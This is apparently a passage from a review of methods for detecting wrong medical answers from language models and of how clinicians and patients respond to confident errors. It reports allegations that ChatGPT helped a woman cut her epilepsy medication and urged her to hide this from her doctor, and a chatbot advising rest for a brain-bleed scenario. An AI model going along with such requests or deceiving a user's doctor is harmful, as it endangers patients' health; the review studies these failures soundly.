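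Models also differ in how often they change a unanimous answer. Llama 3.1 8B changed up to 54.2% of its wrong unanimous answers but also up to 28.3% of its right ones. On MedQA, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical reasoning model, changed 15.4% of its wrong unanimous answers and 3.7% of its right ones. The same share of kept answers therefore can't be interpreted the same way across models.

### Testing whether the error rate is low enough

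ProbeGuard uses Learn-then-Test (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) to turn its scores into a decision. The method limits the selective risk of the answers the system gives.

It requires calibration questions with known answers. ProbeGuard sorts them into three groups: those with immediate agreement, those with later agreement, and those that never reached agreement, which always go to a clinician. In each of the first two groups, the procedure is:

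1. Rank the questions by score and try 20 cut-offs, which answer the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%.
2. For each cut-off, count the answers given (n) and the errors among them (E).
3. Calculate how likely it would be to see E errors or fewer if the true error rate were exactly at the limit.
4. Among the cut-offs for which this probability is small enough, use the one that answers the most questions.

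The probability in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution. With a limit of α, it is:

p = Σ C(n, k) αᵏ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to E

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. A small p means that an error rate at or above the limit would rarely produce so few errors.

Testing 20 cut-offs in two groups means running 40 tests, any of which could pass by luck, so p has to be below 0.05 ÷ 40 = 0.00125. If the limit is 15% and a cut-off leaves 200 calibration questions answered, 20 of them wrongly (10%), p is about 0.025 and the cut-off fails. With 15 errors, p is about 0.001 and it passes. With 200 answers, the observed error rate must be 7.5% or lower to certify a limit of 15%.

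The chosen cut-off has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the limit in the long run. A poor score doesn't invalidate this guarantee, but it reduces the share of questions answered. The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the later ones are drawn independently from the same source.

Wang and colleagues used half of the unanimous MedQA questions for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. With the error limit set at 15%, the system answered 55% of the test questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. No split exceeded the limit. At the same rates, the system would answer about 413 of all 746 questions, with 37 errors, and pass the other 333 to a clinician. Those 333 would include the remaining 63 errors, compared with about 45 in a random sample of the same size.

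This is a modest improvement, and the 15% limit makes it look better than it is. The whole group's error rate was already under the limit, at 13.4%, before ProbeGuard withheld any answers. ProbeGuard had to withhold some because there were too few calibration questions to prove that the error rate was under 15%. With a larger calibration set of 875 questions, it could answer 89% of the unanimous questions at the same limit. It could also meet a 10% limit, but then it answered only 22% of the unanimous questions, and 6.5% of those answers were wrong.

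Only 6.2% of HuatuoGPT-o1's unanimous MedQA answers were wrong, and the system answered 99.7% of those questions at the 15% limit. Here too, answering every unanimous question would have worked almost as well as using ProbeGuard's signals.

Wang and colleagues point out that no score based on votes can certify any answers in the unanimous group. That is true under their procedure, which needs some questions to score higher than others. But token probability isn't based on votes, and it ranks these answers almost as well as ProbeGuard's two signals. The paper doesn't report how many questions token probability could certify alone, which would be the most useful comparison for anyone deciding whether to run the challenge.

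### Emergency medicine and other exceptions

Like set coverage, the certified error rate is an average. In emergency medicine, 26.2% of the unanimous MedQA answers were wrong, as were 19.1% of those the system chose to give, above the 15% limit. In endocrinology the figure was 4.0%. Chance may explain some of the difference, since there were only 42 emergency questions, but a hospital would want to know about it because emergencies leave little time to check an answer.

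When Wang and colleagues pooled MedQA with MMLU-Pro for calibration, they couldn't certify any answers at any limit they tried. As with prediction sets, a hospital would have to calibrate on its own cases, and its clinicians would need to mark several hundred unanimous answers. If they mark some answers wrongly, the guarantee covers only agreement with their marks.

The system answers about 32% of all MedQA questions, all from the unanimous group. A clinician has to answer the remaining 68% unless the system can also certify some of the disputed ones. Even the selected answers were wrong about three times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol's answers to the whole test set in Freyer and colleagues' experiment. Wang and colleagues tested only models with about 8 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether counter-evidence would make a much stronger model change its few wrong answers.

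### Asking a different model

One could also ask a second model instead of challenging the first with documents. Tan and colleagues got somewhat encouraging results with science and trivia questions. A larger Llama model made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model repeatedly got wrong in the same way.

They used this to build a better detector from probes, which here are small classifiers trained to recognise errors from a model's internal state as it processes an answer. Probes that used only the model that gave the answer had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on repeated errors when trained and tested on the same dataset. Adding a probe on a second model raised this to between 0.81 and 0.93. These figures are much higher than ProbeGuard's, but they come from different questions. The method also needs marked answers for training and access to the models'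 internals.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging. It compared 71 models on the four-option questions of MMLU and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Similarly, Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 science questions that both missed.

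These results are compatible with Tan and colleagues' figure. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, whereas the 9.6% includes the many questions the second model got right or answered inconsistently. Free-text answers can also be wrong in more than three ways. A second model helps mainly when it is right and the first is wrong, since two wrong models often give the same answer.

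*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 open models on 200 radiology questions and also formed four teams of three models. Without reference material, all three members of a team chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of the questions, about a third of the teams' errors. All 34 models missed at least two of the questions. Repeated answers were nearly as stable when the error could seriously harm a patient as when the answer was right, with average stability scores of 87.8 and 94.9 out of 100.

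When more models are asked, they are less likely to all give the same wrong answer. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reports that it was rare for nearly all models to be wrong at once on questions derived from MedMCQA. But a majority can still be wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among them was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

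Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much it helps to choose models that fail differently. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the share of false claims that both accept is:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, the overlap would be 1% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, the overlap is 4.2%, and a more varied pair with a correlation of 0.26 reduces it to 3.3%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces the overlap more, from 4.2% to 2.0%.

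The two correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for same-family and different-family pairs of models, using one method of reading the models' internal states. The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another method, the share was slightly higher across families. A hospital choosing a second model should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

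The models should probably also answer separately. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined 14,400 runs of systems in which several copies of a model discuss a medical case. According to their automated auditor, the copies repeated their first opinions instead of rechecking the evidence in 98% of the runs, and a wrong consensus overrode a correct minority in 5%. In that 5%, the discussion removed a disagreement that could have warned a clinician.

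## What confident wrong answers do to clinical decisions

A detector prevents harm only if somebody acts on its warning, and many wrong answers reach people without one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested how doctors respond to wrong answers given without a warning. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. The 44 physicians in the trial, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically, so they had reason to be cautious.

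### A trial with planted errors

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference material and optional suggestions from ChatGPT running GPT-4o. A random half of the physicians were offered the suggestions unchanged. The other half were offered suggestions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Three reviewers, who didn't know which group an answer came from, scored each answer on its list of possible conditions, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

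| Outcome | Sound suggestions | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The loss on the flawed cases must have been larger than these averages, because both groups received sound suggestions on the other three cases. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in correct diagnoses implies a gap of about 29 points on the flawed cases. The physicians would then have diagnosed roughly 62% of the flawed cases correctly, so they usually either rejected the bad suggestion or never looked at it.

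The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so the result is harder to interpret than its title implies. Some of the loss may come from missing good advice rather than following bad advice. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes an earlier Pakistani trial in which 58 physicians averaged 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. The cases and scoring may have differed, but physicians with half-flawed suggestions quite possibly still did better than they would have alone.

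An error rate of 50% is also far higher than that of current models on exam questions. If each flawed case lowers the score by 29 points, the average loss from a model that is wrong 5% of the time would be about 1.4 points. This estimate assumes that doctors stay equally alert when errors are rare, and they may not.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives some idea of how wrong answers affect clinicians who have come to trust a system. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers coped better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still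 fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Deference also affects patients' treatment. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a machine had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and clotting.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, provides some evidence against the idea that physicians copy a chatbot's suggestions wholesale. A program couldn't distinguish the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot from the notes of those whose patients hadn't (p = 0.81). But if the chatbot was usually right, copying it and working independently would produce much the same notes, so the trial provides little evidence about how physicians respond to its wrong suggestions.

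### Citations that seem to support the answer

Many medical systems now cite sources so that doctors can check their answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions from a pool taken almost entirely from MedMCQA and MedQA. After answering alone, the physicians saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook, along with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and then gave their final answer.

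The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one citation supported CORA, and in 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians often didn't notice when this happened.

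These numbers are small, and nobody assigned the good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have judged its sources more generously.

Too little trust in CORA led to more wrong final answers in this study than too much. In the 171 cases where the physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician kept the wrong answer 61 times. Physicians abandoned a right answer because of wrong advice from CORA only 17 times. If they had accepted everything CORA proposed, they would have scored 87.5%. A good uncertainty score could therefore help doctors catch wrong answers and also make them more willing to accept answers that are probably right.

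There is less evidence on whether a confident tone itself makes people trust an answer. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which even random citations raised people's reported trust. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes over-reliance worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

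### People asking about their own symptoms

Patients usually have no second opinion to compare with a chatbot's. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, nearly one in five of which were about personal symptoms or conditions. Questions about personal symptoms were more common in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed.

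In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches. Each person read one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors and treated the symptoms as their own. They had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered.

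When the researchers gave the models the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

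During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed. Users were also only slightly better than chance at picking the correct condition from the model's suggestions. The model suggested 2.21 conditions on average, of which 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions that users finally listed.

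A confidence score might help at that second step, but only if each suggested condition has its own score, because the reply often contains both the right condition and wrong ones.

Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Sampling several answers to the second user's message might have exposed the error, but if the error depended on the wording, the system would also have had to rephrase the message. When asked to explain their choices, two users gave answers that suggested they had treated the chatbot like a person, and one wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

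Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The models date from 2024, and the participants were healthy people paid £2.25, not frightened patients. Newer models may ask users better questions, but exam scores evidently don't measure that ability.

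### Two cases of harm

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3 mg. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

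The poisoning is well established, but ChatGPT's part in it is not, because the doctors never saw the conversation. The man said he had read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride. The doctors think the reply was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning. If the man saw a similar answer, it was true for some purposes but dangerous when applied to food, and a detector that checked it as a chemical fact would have passed it. In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*. None repeated the mistake, but Illingworth was more worried about what their answers left out.

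In the second case, now before a California court, the parents of a 31-year-old Seattle engineer are suing OpenAI. She had had epilepsy for about 17 years and died in February 2026. According to *“华人女工程师癫痫离世”背后* in the Chinese magazine 新周刊 (2026), her parents allege that ChatGPT helped her reduce her medication, reassured her when she described symptoms, and encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctor. The medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy, and the level of the drug in her body was about a fifth of the lowest effective level.

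Those findings fit the parents' account, but they don't show what ChatGPT told her or whether she would have cut the dose anyway. She worried that the drug was affecting her speech and thinking before job interviews. *אל תספרי לרופא* (גואטה, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention. If the allegations are true, the harm came from many replies that went along with what she wanted. A score for each answer might have missed that, because any one reply may not have looked uncertain.

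### From exam questions to consultations

A MedQA question presents all the findings at once, but a doctor starts with a complaint and has to decide what to ask. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases presented in stages. The models had to list the possible conditions (the differential diagnosis), choose tests, make a final diagnosis and plan treatment. They did best on the final diagnosis, which is the task closest to an exam question. On the differential diagnosis, many failed more than 80% of the questions.

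That figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because each question had several right options and a model failed unless it chose all of them and nothing else. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time would get all ten right in about 20% of cases (0.85¹⁰). In a regression from the same study, accuracy on differential diagnosis was about 21 percentage points lower than on final diagnosis, which is a better guide to the size of the problem.

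Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early. Their scoring doesn't fully establish this, because it also marks lists that are too long as failures. They also left optional reasoning settings off, so the newer models in the test, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, would probably do better in normal use.

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 existing confidence scores with its own method, MedConf, as models receive more information about each case. The test used 583 cases from three datasets, including 181 from MedQA with the answer options removed. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 diagnosed each case from its first sentence or exchange, then from 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and all of the text.

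The wrong diagnosis "anticholinergic toxicity", which the model writes in five tokens, illustrates how existing scores can fail. The model gives the first token, "Ant", a low probability, but once that is written it gives the rest probabilities close to 1, so the average is still high, at 0.754. Scores based on repeated answers can fail for a different reason. A patient who reports only a fever could have many illnesses, but a model may answer "flu" every time because flu is common.

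MedConf works in four steps:

1. The model makes a diagnosis from what the patient has said so far.
2. A program retrieves 15 passages about that disease, and the model turns them into a list of expected symptoms, each marked by importance.
3. The model labels each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted by the patient's account.
4. It weighs these labels and gives a confidence from 0 to 100.

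For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, the model suggests appendicitis. The fever fits, but other important symptoms are missing, so its confidence is only 30.

On the MedQA cases, MedConf had an AUROC of 0.796 with Llama and 0.690 with GPT-4.1, a small improvement over the best existing scores, which reached 0.766 and 0.667. The improvement was larger on the other two datasets. For one of those two, MedConf's AUROC with Llama is 0.722 in the main results but 0.772 in a later test of its components, so that figure needs checking.

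Ren and colleagues also report correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between MedConf's confidence and accuracy. These seem to be calculated from averages at the six levels of information. Accuracy rose almost steadily with more text, so a simple count of the patient's sentences would correlate with accuracy nearly as strongly.

In a more practical test, an automated doctor kept questioning a simulated patient until its confidence passed a threshold:

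| Score used to decide when to stop | Average messages per consultation | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 5.2 | 24% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 18.0 | 30% |
| Stated confidence | 25.0 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |

Overconfidence does visible harm here, because the first system stopped asking questions after a few messages. However, the round percentages suggest about 50 consultations, so the difference between 30% and 36% would be only three patients. A different threshold might also have shortened the consultations that used stated confidence. Even the best systems were wrong about nearly two-thirds of the patients.

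Models can also be prompted to ask more questions. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that BODHI, a framework designed to make models more cautious and inquisitive, raised one model's rate of asking an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%. Its developers have tested it only on written cases.

### What a detector does to 1,000 answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. A detector catches 60% of the wrong answers but also flags 20% of the right ones:

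| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Right | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

A clinician has to review 240 answers, and 5.3% of the other 760 are wrong. With a single cut-off, the AUROC depends only on the two rates:

AUROC = 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.70

A typical detector tested on medical questions seems to cut errors from 100 to 40, but only if the clinician corrects every flagged error and never changes a right answer to a wrong one.

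Chanda and colleagues' results show how far a real reviewer can fall short of that. CORA was wrong on 92 occasions, and the physicians ended up with the right answer on 31 of them (34%). It was right on 644, and they ended up with a wrong answer on 67 (10%). Here are the same 240 flagged answers with three kinds of reviewer:

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors left in 1,000 answers |
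|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Corrects 80%, spoils 2% | 48 | 4 | 56 |
| Like the physicians with CORA | 20 | 19 | 99 |

In the last row, the clinician reviews 240 answers, but the number of errors hardly changes. This is a pessimistic case, because those physicians had no reference books and no warning that an answer was doubtful. A specialist with time to look things up should do much better. The benefit of a detector therefore depends as much on the reviewer as on the AUROC.

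Three-quarters of the flagged answers in this example are right, and that share grows as models improve. A clinician who reviews mostly correct answers may well start approving them without much thought, a problem known as alarm fatigue. False alarms can also do harm directly. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which erroneous alerts in prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

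Unflagged answers carry the opposite risk, because a doctor may assume they are right. Suppose a doctor who reads all 1,000 answers without a detector catches half of the 100 errors, leaving 50. If the doctor instead reads only the flagged answers, 40 errors go unread. The doctor then has three-quarters fewer answers to read, but must correct more than 50 of the 60 flagged errors to leave fewer than before. If the detector relies on disagreement, the 40 unread errors will also include the unanimous ones, which look the most trustworthy.

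The AUROC also doesn't show which errors get through, because it weights all errors equally. The 40 errors missed here could include dangerous drug doses, or none more serious than a wrong eponym (a disease or sign named after a person). A hospital could use a stricter cut-off for questions about doses, but this would cause more false alarms on those questions.

### Showing the uncertainty to doctors

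Few studies have shown clinicians an uncertainty score and measured what they did with it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* did this with 72 physicians, all with AI training. They evaluated six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and the suggestions for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three models of different families.

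Physicians with the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The overall score also doesn't show whether a low rating ever led physicians to reject a sound suggestion.

The planted errors probably made the display look better than it would in practice, because there was no particular reason for the three rating models to share errors that researchers had inserted. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models often share the errors they make on their own, and the display might well show a green light for those.

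For now, users bear much of the responsibility for noticing errors. OpenAI tells users of its healthcare product to verify the information and exercise independent judgement, according to terms quoted in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. Maximin Lange, one of BODHI's developers, told Managed Healthcare Executive that the system should show its uncertainty, because disagreeing with a fluent recommendation takes energy that a doctor on a busy shift may not have.

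The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts some of that burden on developers. It requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to be designed to help the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias, and to come with instructions that state their accuracy. Like the benchmark figure in the trial, a stated average accuracy can help a doctor decide how much to trust the system in general, but not which answers to check.
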